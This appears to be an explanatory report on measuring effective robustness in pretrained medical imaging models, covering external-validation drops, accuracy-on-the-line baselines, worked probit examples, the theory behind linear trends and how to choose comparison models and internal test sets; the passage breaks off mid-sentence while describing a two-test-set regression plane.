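# Effective robustness or higher internal accuracy: explaining smaller external-site drops in pretrained medical imaging models

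## What a smaller performance drop at an external hospital can mean

Medical imaging models are neural networks that read X-rays, scans or tissue slides, for instance to flag a tumour or outline an organ. Most perform worse at a hospital that contributed no training data than at the one that did. Models pretrained on a large separate collection of images often show a smaller drop. Pretraining may have made them less sensitive to the change of hospital. Alternatively, they may have been more accurate at the original hospital, and any equally accurate model would have shown an equally small drop. The measure called effective robustness distinguishes between these explanations by comparing a model's performance on unfamiliar data with the performance predicted from its results on familiar data.

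### Basic terms

In pretraining, a network learns from a large dataset, often everyday photographs or a pool of scans. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on the medical task. A from-scratch model skips pretraining and learns only from the task's training cases.

A model's internal performance is its score on task cases that developers held back for testing. Its external performance is its score on cases from a hospital, scanner or population that supplied no task training data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that internal test data match the training data in hospital, time period and patient ethnicity. External test data differ in some of these respects. Any such difference between training and test data is a distribution shift, so machine-learning papers call internal data "in-distribution" (ID) and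 external data "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

Most results in this field use one of three scores. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Dice score measures how closely the model's outline matches an expert's. It is twice the area where the two outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, found a median accuracy of 89.4%, a median AUC of 0.903 and a median Dice of 0.89. Only 77 of those studies had an external test.

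### How common external drops are

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that externally validated a total of 86 algorithms. Seventy of the 86 (81%) performed worse on external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), including 21 (24%) for which it fell by at least 0.10. The other 28 that performed worse dropped by less than 0.05. Four algorithms improved by 0.05 or more, according to the breakdown in Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

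Yu and colleagues also looked for study characteristics associated with a larger or smaller drop and found none. Their percentages describe only published algorithms whose developers ran an external test, a sample that probably makes algorithms look better than they typically are.

Newer reviews also report drops on external data, but smaller ones. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six CT and MRI studies from 2022 to 2025 that met their criteria, with a median AUC drop of about 0.03. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reports consistently lower AUCs on external data, though nobody had externally tested any of the MRI models it reviewed. Outside imaging, the meta-analysis *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reports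 an average AUC change of −0.037, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, a far wider spread than chance would produce. A drop is therefore the normal result, but its size is hard to predict for any particular model.

### Drop, retained share and external performance can disagree

Suppose two models both perform worse at a new hospital, and we want to know which is more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models, shown as A and B in the table below. Model C is an invented example added for this report. The performance drop is internal minus external performance, and the retained share is external divided by internal performance.

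| Model | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Performance drop | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 93.8% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 84.4% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 93.3% |

B has the highest external accuracy, A keeps the largest share of its internal accuracy, and C has the smallest drop. On a two-class task with equal numbers of cases in each class, guessing at random would beat all of them on drop and retained share, because it scores 0.50 at every hospital. A small drop alone is therefore not a reason to choose a model. For a hospital that had to install one of these models and cared only about accuracy on its own patients, B would be the best choice by a small margin.

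Taori and colleagues nonetheless want to call A more robust than B, because its accuracy drops much less. They object to ranking models by external accuracy alone because internal accuracy is a confounder. It differs between the models and is correlated with external accuracy. They propose measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's external accuracy exceeds that of ordinary models with the same internal accuracy. Two models are not enough to calculate effective robustness. If ordinary models with an internal accuracy of 0.80 typically fall to 0.75 externally, and those at 0.90 typically fall to 0.76, neither A nor B has any effective robustness.

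### Where the idea came from

The work behind this proposal began with a worry that image classifiers' scores might reflect familiarity with particular test images, because researchers had tuned the classifiers against the same public test sets for about a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They drew about 2,000 new images from the same source, followed the original labelling instructions and tested 30 existing models. Every model lost accuracy. If over-tuning were the cause, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Two widely used network families fell from about 93% to about 85%, while the best model fell only from 97.1% to 93.0%.

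The follow-up, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added a rebuilt test set for ImageNet, a much larger photograph benchmark, and fitted straight lines to the results. In percentages:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one, and the drop shrinks as accuracy rises. On the CIFAR-10 line, a model with 86% original accuracy should get about 72.6% on the new images, a drop of 13.4 points. A model with 96% should get about 89.5%, a drop of 6.5 points. The better model's drop is about half the size, and it retains a higher share of its accuracy (93% against 84%), but both models are on the same line, so these differences reflect its higher original accuracy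 and not any additional robustness.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, but warn that it should not be taken as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the probability of a correct answer follows the cumulative normal curve as a function of skill minus difficulty. If all the test images become harder by the same amount, enough to lower one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 63%, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops only to 87%. The stronger classifier's skill was well above the difficulty of most images, so it gets fewer additional images wrong.

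A model with a smaller drop in accuracy than another can still have a larger relative increase in errors. In the 2018 experiment, one model's accuracy fell 7.1 points, from 96.6% to 89.5%, and its error rate roughly tripled. A weaker model's accuracy fell 8.3 points, from 93.5% to 85.2%, but its error rate grew 2.3-fold.

Taori and colleagues then used the regularity to measure robustness, by checking whether a model was more accurate than it predicted. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to increase robustness gave little or no accuracy beyond the prediction on natural shifts, where the images come unaltered from a new source. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it didn't help consistently. One model trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the prediction, while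 another trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far the pattern extends beyond rebuilt benchmarks. It held for satellite images from later years and for wildlife camera photographs from new locations, and changing a network's design or training length did not move it off the line. The pattern failed for some artificial image corruptions and, importantly for medicine, for tissue slides from a new hospital. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had higher internal and external accuracy than from-scratch networks on each of the three tasks they plotted. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the pretrained networks stayed on the from-scratch line, so their internal gain predicted their external gain. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line.

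### Why a pretrained model may drop less

In medical imaging, a smaller external drop can reflect either effective robustness or higher internal accuracy, and the usual published comparison cannot distinguish them. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that a pretrained 3D segmentation network had a Dice of 0.849 internally and 0.749 externally, while the same design trained from scratch had 0.824 and 0.704. The pretrained network's drop was smaller, at 0.100 rather than 0.120. The same pattern would appear without any special robustness if external Dice rose steeply enough with internal Dice across ordinary models.

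Real robustness would be easiest to recognise if two models performed equally well internally but one did better externally. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a result close to this. Adapted versions of DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained image model, roughly matched task-specific networks on most internal comparisons and outperformed them on all eight external test sets. A plausible explanation, conjectured by Miller and colleagues, is that varied pretraining images teach a network to ignore things like camera angle, which a narrow training set would never force it to ignore. In medical imaging, the network would learn to ignore differences in scanner or stain. However, pretraining does not guarantee this. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites work in which many pretrained pathology models encoded features of particular medical centres more strongly than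 the biology.

An external cohort may also be easier or harder because of its patients, whatever the scanner. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, a model for detecting neck fractures kept its sensitivity (the share of fractures it caught) in a group of older trauma patients, at 86% against 85%, but its specificity (the share of fracture-free patients it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70%. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes an eye-tumour model whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another centre, possibly because the tumours there turned malignant at a different rate. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that the external set for one algorithm in the Yu review was a public breast ultrasound collection full of very straightforward cases.

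Case selection alone can change the size of a performance drop or even turn it into a gain. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, they drew three versions from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily human workers had matched the photographs to their labels. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on one version, −3.2 on another and +2.1 on the third. If a pretrained model and one trained from scratch are tested on the same internal and external cohorts, an easy external cohort helps both, so their drops are still somewhat comparable. If the drops come from different papers with different hospitals, comparing them is close to worthless.

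Chance alone can quite often explain a smaller drop. External test sets in radiology are usually much smaller than the development sets. The smallest external cohort that Suleman and colleagues list had 120 cases, and at that size a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 83% to 95%. Comparing two models' drops involves four measured scores, each with its own error, so a difference of two or three points between drops can easily be noise in a cohort that small. By comparison, the new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images, and the uncertainty on each score was at most about one point either way.

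### What turns on the answer

Hospitals often have little more than internal results by which to judge a model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviewed 705 studies on adapting pretrained models to medical images and could confirm an independent external test in 173 (24.5%). In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 biomedical models and found that 9.8% had robustness evidence that included data from external sites and 31.4% had no robustness assessment.

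Whether a hospital can infer external reliability from an internal score depends on which explanation holds. If external accuracy closely follows internal accuracy for the kind of shift in question, the model with the best internal score will probably also do best elsewhere, and past models show roughly how much accuracy it will lose. If pretraining adds robustness beyond what internal accuracy predicts, a pretrained model with a slightly lower internal score could be the better one to install. Where internal and external accuracy are only loosely related, as with the tissue slides, the internal score is a poor guide and the hospital has to test on its own patients. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) found that strong results on the source data did not guarantee strong results elsewhere, and it recommends external tests for each task.

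If pretraining improves external performance only by raising internal accuracy, then more labelled cases from the home hospital, or better tuning, should give the same improvement, and developers can choose whichever is cheapest. If pretraining improves external performance beyond what internal accuracy predicts, a developer who drops it because a from-scratch model has caught up internally will lose performance at other hospitals, and the loss won't show up on the internal test set.

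## How effective robustness is calculated

Effective robustness requires an internal and an external test score for the model in question, and the same two scores for a set of ordinary comparison models. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both work in roughly this order:

1. Test every comparison model on both test sets and plot it as a point, with internal accuracy on the horizontal axis and external accuracy on the vertical axis.
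2. Rescale both axes with the probit or logit function.
3. Fit a straight line, the baseline line, to the comparison models only.
4. Find the value on the line at the internal accuracy of the model in question, and convert it back to ordinary accuracy. This is the expected external accuracy.
5. Subtract it from the external accuracy that the model actually achieved.

Taori and colleagues write the result as

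ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ is its internal accuracy and acc₂ is its external accuracy. The function β is the baseline, so β(x) is the external accuracy expected of an ordinary model with internal accuracy x. Effective robustness, ρ, is zero for a model on the baseline and positive for a model above it. Rescaling affects only how the baseline is drawn, and ρ is still measured in ordinary accuracy points.

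### Rescaling the axes

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ. It turns an accuracy of 0.50 into 0, 0.80 into 0.84, 0.90 into 1.28 and 0.95 into 1.64. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the same four values into 0, 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94. Both functions stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so a step from 0.98 to 0.99 becomes much larger than a step from 0.50 to 0.51. Miller and colleagues use the probit, while Taori and colleagues use the logit because it gave them the best fits.

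Without rescaling, a straight line can predict impossible accuracies. The CIFAR-10 line that Recht and colleagues fitted on ordinary axes predicts a negative accuracy on the new images for any model that scores below 43% on the old ones. The fit is also worse. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares the two versions for 66 ImageNet models. The line on ordinary axes misses one model by 4.4 points, while the largest miss on probit axes is 1.0 point. Many of the robustness gains people look for are only one or two points, so a baseline that can be off by four points is not much use for detecting them.

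With probit axes, the baseline is

β(x) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(x) + intercept)

### A worked example

Take an invented baseline with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.3. For a model with an internal accuracy of 0.90, the probit value is 1.282. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.982, and Φ(0.982) is 0.837, the expected external accuracy. The same steps for three models on the line give:

| Internal accuracy | Probit value | After subtracting 0.3 | Expected external accuracy | Performance drop | Retained share |
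|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.542 | 0.706 | 9.4 points | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 1.282 | 0.982 | 0.837 | 6.3 points | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 1.345 | 0.911 | 3.9 points | 0.96 |

All three have zero effective robustness, despite their different drops and retained shares.

Two invented pretrained models, P and Q, both have an internal accuracy of 0.95. P has an external accuracy of 0.91, so its effective robustness is 0.910 − 0.911, or −0.1 points, which is practically zero. Q has an external accuracy of 0.93 and an effective robustness of +1.9 points. If the 0.90 model in the table is the from-scratch version of both, the drops are 6.3 points for the from-scratch model, 4.0 for P and 2.0 for Q. In a paper that reported only these drops, both pretrained models would look more robust than the from-scratch model, even though only Q has an effective robustness above zero.

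The choice of axes affects the result even in this example. A straight line through the 0.80 and 0.90 models on ordinary axes would predict 0.902 at 0.95, so P would appear to have 0.8 points of effective robustness.

### Relative robustness

Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in external accuracy that an intervention such as pretraining brings:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

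Here f′ is the model with the intervention and f is the same model without it. Compared with the 0.90 model, P has a relative robustness of +7.3 points and Q of +9.3. Substituting the definition of ρ splits that gain into two parts:

τ(f′) = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

The first bracket is the external gain that higher internal accuracy would bring to any model, and the second is the change in effective robustness. The split is 7.4 + 1.9 for Q and 7.4 − 0.1 for P, so higher internal accuracy accounts for about four-fifths of Q's external improvement and all of P's.

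A useful robustness intervention should have positive values of both ρ and τ. P shows why a positive τ is not enough. Pretraining made P much better at the new hospital, but only by as much as its internal accuracy predicts. A hospital might still be happy with P, but a researcher would be wrong to credit its result to robustness.

A positive ρ is not enough either, because a model can have one and still be less accurate on both internal and external data. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good model with random guessing produces models above the line. On a two-class task, replacing half the answers of the table's 0.95 model with coin flips lowers its internal accuracy to 0.725 and its external accuracy from 0.911 to about 0.705. The baseline external accuracy at 0.725 is 0.617, so the altered model has an effective robustness of nearly 9 points, but its relative robustness is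 worse than −20 points.

Something similar happens in practice with adversarial training, which means training a network on images deliberately altered to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested such networks on short video clips, scoring each on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours. On one video dataset, the networks averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. On another, the figures were +4.9 and −0.7. The networks were steadier from frame to frame than their internal accuracy predicted, but less accurate on the shifted test than networks with ordinary training.

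### How closely ordinary models follow the line

The calculated effective robustness is only as reliable as the baseline used in the subtraction. Miller and colleagues used R² to measure how well a straight line on probit axes fits many pairs of test sets. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled external accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Trained on | Tested externally on | R² | Models |
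|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CINIC-10, a different benchmark | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | STL-10, a different benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
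| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, from-scratch models | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The fit is very good for everyday photographs but much looser for wildlife camera images, where the line for models trained from scratch explains only about half the variation. Small effective robustness values are unreliable when measured against a line that fits this loosely.

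R² can also overstate how well a baseline fits, because it tends to be higher when the models cover a wide range of accuracies. The 66 ImageNet models that Mania and Sra analysed ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy. The typical distance in accuracy points between the comparison models and the line is therefore worth reporting as well.

The opposite problem arises when all the models have similar internal accuracy. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested frozen pretrained blood-cell models on images from unfamiliar sources. Their internal accuracies all lay between 0.98 and 0.997, a range so narrow that it barely constrained the slope of the fitted line. The resulting effective robustness values mostly repeated the models' external ranking, and the study relied instead on comparing the rankings directly. Adding weaker comparison models would widen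 the range and help determine the slope, provided those models follow the same trend.

### What extra training data did for ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to 78 standard models, trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set and without any robustness technique. They then compared 30 models trained on much more data with this baseline. The values below are for ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set.

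| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, several sizes | 1 billion Instagram images | about +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |
| Five "BiT-M" networks | The full ImageNet collection of 21,841 classes | −0.3 to −1.4 |

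Two of these networks were trained on the same 300 million images, but one fell above the line and the other below it. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter more than the number of images.

These values should be compared with the scatter of the standard models, which by definition have no special robustness. Among them, GoogLeNet was 1.0 point above the line and a wide version of ResNet-101 was 0.9 points below it. The −0.23 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the +1.1 is barely outside that range. The Instagram result is more convincing because four networks of different sizes all had values between 1.3 and 1.6.

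The gains are also small next to the problem. For EfficientNet-L2, extra data reduced the expected drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

The model with the highest effective robustness in the table shows why relative robustness should be reported too. It had almost no practical advantage over two standard networks with the same 152-layer design. Its internal accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 77.4% and 78.3% for the standard networks. Based on the ImageNet slope of 1.11 from Recht and colleagues, its estimated external accuracy was about 0.7 points higher than one network's and 0.5 points lower than the other's.

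Taori and colleagues also tested the effect of removing data. They cut the number of images per class by factors of up to 32 and, in a separate test, reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. These cuts changed accuracy but not effective robustness. More data of the same kind seems to move a model along the line, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

The same check can be applied to model size. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing image changes, found that larger versions of one network design had smaller accuracy drops. It then calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation left between model size and external accuracy after removing the part that internal accuracy explains. It concluded that higher internal accuracy explained the improvement, rather than the larger number of parameters. Like effective robustness, this method tests whether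 external accuracy improves beyond what internal accuracy explains, but it doesn't require reading values off a line.

### Why the models fall on a line

Mania and Sra propose that models' internal and external accuracies fall close to a line because the models make similar mistakes. Suppose a stronger model correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does, plus some more. Its lead on each test set is the share of these additional images in that set. If moving from the internal to the external test set changes this share by about the same factor for every pair of models, each internal point gained corresponds to about the same number of external points, so the models lie close to a line.

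Real models come close to this ordering. For every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and for 76% of pairs the figure was below 5%. If three models with internal accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are perfectly ordered, and the shift is as large as the one between the two ImageNet test sets, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. Mania and Sra construct a case with independent mistakes in which it is 16.3 points off.

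On this account, a new model can deviate from the line if it is right about images that become much more common externally, or if it makes different mistakes from earlier models. Pretraining on unusual data could plausibly cause either. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from varied sources, makes different mistakes from earlier models, but they left testing this to others.

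Miller and colleagues take a different route and prove that a line appears in a deliberately simple setting. Treat each image as a list of d numbers, x, and suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. At the home hospital, images of class y scatter around the centre y·μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. At the new hospital, two things change:

- The vector μ becomes αμ + bΔ. The factor α describes how much of the original difference between the classes survives, and b is the size of an added displacement in a random direction Δ. (Miller and colleagues write β for b, which would clash with the baseline function here.)
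- The spread becomes γσ, so γ above 1 means noisier images.

A linear classifier has a list of weights, θ, and chooses the class by the sign of θ·x. Its internal accuracy depends only on how far the class centre lies from the decision boundary, measured in units of the spread:

acc₁ = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

Replacing μ and σ with their new values and applying the probit function gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

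The slope is α/γ because the shift weakens the signal by the same factor α and increases the noise by the same factor γ for every classifier, regardless of how its weights were obtained.

The last term could push a model off the line, depending on how well the weights happen to align with Δ. A classifier trained only on home data has no information about Δ, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. By the theorem, the deviation from the line is at most (b/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d) with probability at least 1 − δ. If b/(γσ) is 0.5 and d is 100,000, the deviation is below 0.0043 probit units with 95% probability, or less than 0.2 accuracy points. With d = 100, the limit is 0.136 units, which can be more than 5 points.

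The slope also determines how the drop changes as models improve. With α/γ = 0.7, the value in Miller and colleagues' simulation, internal accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 predict external accuracies of 0.722, 0.815 and 0.875, which are drops of 7.8, 8.5 and 7.5 points. A more accurate model can therefore have a larger drop than a less accurate one when both are equally robust, so the steady shrinking of the drop in the worked example is not a general rule.

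The theorem covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour and random-forest models followed the same line in the simulation. It also gives a line with no intercept, whereas Miller and colleagues allow for one when they describe real test sets. The theorem is best read as showing that a line can arise from simple assumptions, not as a way to predict a hospital's slope.

### How pretraining could lift a model above the line

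The proof assumes that the weights are independent of Δ, but pretraining can violate this assumption. If the pretraining images contain information about the direction of the shift, the weights may partly align with it. The last term is then no longer zero, and external accuracy rises above the line. In the example with a slope of 0.7 and b/(γσ) = 0.5, an alignment of 0.2 would add 0.1 on the probit scale. A model with an internal accuracy of 0.95 would have an external accuracy of 0.895 instead of 0.875, an effective robustness of 1.9 percentage points.

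Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third source that resembled the external one. External accuracy improved, but internal accuracy got worse. For each amount of added data, the models fell roughly along a separate line.

For tissue slides, Δ might be a difference in staining, which a network could learn about from other laboratories' slides but probably not from everyday photographs. This would fit the mixed results for fine-tuned networks on ordinary images.

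It also means that a model may have a high ρ only because it was trained on data similar to the external data. On a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points among models with extra training data. They warn that the extra data may have contained renditions.

The blood-cell study tested the effect of exposure directly by fine-tuning a model on images from one source at a time. For two of the three sources, training on that same source gave the largest gain. For the third, training on its own images and on another source's gave nearly equal gains in F1 (0.321 and 0.325), a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The fine-tuning used labelled images, so some of the gain came from learning the task as well as from becoming familiar with the scanner.

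### When theory predicts no useful line

In the Gaussian model, the linear relationship between internal and external accuracy depends on the noise keeping the same relative variation across features. If some features vary more than others in the internal data and the new hospital adds equal noise to all of them, classifiers with the same internal accuracy can differ in external accuracy. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44 with equal noise on every pixel, but 0.93 with noise that matched the photographs' pattern of variation. Real shifts between hospitals can also break the linear relationship, as happened with the tissue slides in the Camelyon17 dataset.

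Later work found that the line can slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights. They made the geographic region a misleading clue to the label and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that had fully memorised the corrupted training set, those with higher internal accuracy had lower external accuracy. The usual upward trend returned with clean labels. It also remained, though weaker, when training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors.

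Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model can fit wrong labels only by using nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task. These features do little harm on data like the training data, but a shift that acts against them can make correct predictions wrong. For a linear classifier, they prove that, under certain conditions on its weights and margins, the chance of such an error is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features in use. More training data can make the problem worse, because the same rate of label errors then gives the model more wrong labels to memorise. A usable medical dataset should have far fewer wrong labels than this experiment did, so a full reversal of the trend seems unlikely there, though a weaker trend is more plausible.

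In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test set capable of exposing shortcuts should not show a strong positive correlation between internal and external accuracy, so a tight line can also be a sign that the test set fails to expose them. Their 2026 version derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still had one.

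Suppose a chest X-ray model relies on a scanner mark that is correlated with disease at both the home and the external hospital. The mark improves the model's accuracy at both. The comparison models' internal and external accuracies may fall close to a line, and the model's effective robustness may be zero or positive. The same model could still fail badly at a third hospital where the mark is unrelated to disease.

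## Choosing the comparison models and the internal test set

The baseline line is supposed to show how ordinary models perform at the new hospital, so it depends on which models count as ordinary and which test set counts as internal. Changing either choice can change whether the same pretrained model has effective robustness.

### Building the comparison set

The comparison models for a pretrained medical model should start from random weights and learn from the same task training cases and labels. Many networks that papers treat as ordinary baselines start from ImageNet weights instead. Comparing the medical model with a line fitted to those networks shows what medical pretraining adds to ImageNet pretraining. That comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the full effect of pretraining.

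The comparison models should include the pretrained model's architecture and several others. The range of their internal performance has to include the pretrained model's, preferably with some models above it and some below. Two easy ways to widen this range are to train models on random subsets of the cases and to save checkpoints, which are copies of a network partway through training.

These weakened models are useful only if they follow the same line as fully trained ones. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of classifier, from a linear one trained on raw pixels to deep networks. They varied the deep networks' depth from 18 to 101 layers and their learning rate by a factor of a million. They also trained on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images, and tested the deep networks after each of 350 passes through the data. All the models followed the original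 line, with R² above 0.99. On satellite images, the fit was equally good for average accuracy, while R² for accuracy in the worst-performing region was lower but still above 0.91.

With medical images, models trained on subsets of the data and intermediate checkpoints may form a trend of their own, so it is worth marking them in the plot and leaving them out if they do. Checkpoints from one training run are also far from independent, so 350 of them give little information about how much separately trained models scatter. A workable design might be to train four architectures on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the patients, with three random starts for each combination, which gives 48 models before any checkpoints. The subsets should be random samples of patients, because taking only one scanner or one year would change the training distribution as well as the amount of data.

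The comparison set should exclude models that use robustness techniques, such as recolouring slides to imitate other laboratories' stains, because they could raise the line that the pretrained model has to beat. The set shouldn't be too narrow either, since a biased sample of models can hide the true relation between internal and external accuracy, as Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022) argue.

### When the comparison models are too weak

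Training on subsets of the data or using earlier checkpoints adds only weaker models, but the pretrained model is often more accurate than any model trained from scratch. The fitted line must then be extrapolated beyond its data, where small errors in the slope cause larger errors in the predicted external accuracy.

The earlier invented baseline had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.3. If all the comparison models had internal accuracies close to 0.80, the range would be so narrow that the data might fit any slope from 0.9 to 1.1. The expected external accuracy would be the same for all these slopes at an internal accuracy of 0.80, but at 0.95 it could be anything from 0.897 to 0.923. Model P, with an external accuracy of 0.91, would then have an effective robustness between −1.3 and +1.3 points, and model Q, with 0.93, between +0.7 and +3.3.

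The trend may also stop being linear outside the range where it has been measured. The two most accurate CIFAR-10 models that Miller and colleagues tested, both trained with extra unlabelled photographs, fell below the line on one rebuilt test set and above it on another. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data caused this or whether a straight line stops fitting at very high accuracy.

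If the pretrained model has higher internal performance than every from-scratch model, the best remedy is to train stronger from-scratch models, with larger networks, better tuning or more labelled cases from the home hospital. If they still fall short, matching internal performance is safer than extending the line fitted to the from-scratch models. A developer can fine-tune the pretrained model on fewer cases so that its internal performance equals that of the best from-scratch model, then compare the two external scores directly. Matching also suits a team that can train only a few models, or a task where internal and external scores don't fall along a line.

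The match has to be close, because near an internal accuracy of 0.90 on the example baseline, a one-point mismatch changes the expected external accuracy by about 1.4 points. Choosing the matched models on separate validation cases avoids picking one whose test score was high by chance. Even a good match tests a weakened version of the pretrained model, while the line assesses the model a hospital would install. The line is therefore the better choice when the comparison models cover the pretrained model's accuracy range.

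### What "internal" means after pretraining

An internal test set should not contain near-copies of the training cases. An older version of the wildlife camera dataset did, because its creators divided each camera's images at random. The cameras take photographs in bursts, so frames of the same animal seconds apart could land in both the training and the test set. Miller and colleagues found that nearly all fine-tuned models had high internal scores on this version but very different external ones, so plotting external against internal scores gave an almost vertical line. The relationship between the two scores was much clearer in the newer version, which divides the images by date. In medicine, the equivalent mistake is to put slices or repeat scans from one patient on both sides of the split.

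Splitting by patient still leaves a problem for pretrained models, because they have also learned from a second dataset. Miller and colleagues continue to call the task's own test set "in-distribution" but acknowledge that the additional training data changes the term's meaning.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that the choice of internal test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set, as the external test. When ImageNet was the internal test set, the YFCC models looked more robust because they generally had higher external accuracy than ImageNet models with the same internal accuracy. The ImageNet models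 mostly had the advantage when held-out YFCC images were used instead.

Models tend to score lower on an internal test set that doesn't match their training data. That lowers their expected external score, so the same external result looks more impressive.

### Predicting external accuracy from two internal test sets

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to give each training dataset its own internal test set and predict external accuracy from both scores together:

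1. Hold out a labelled test set from each training dataset. The captioned collections had no class labels, so Shi and colleagues matched captions or tags to ImageNet class names, kept images that matched exactly one class and took 50 test images per class.
2. Train models on each dataset alone, on random subsets of 5% to 50% of it, and on mixtures of the two datasets.
3. Score every model on both internal test sets and the external one, using only the classes that all three share.
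4. Fit a plane to the logit-scaled scores of all these models.
5. Subtract the external accuracy that the plane predicts from the accuracy that the model achieved.

The plane is

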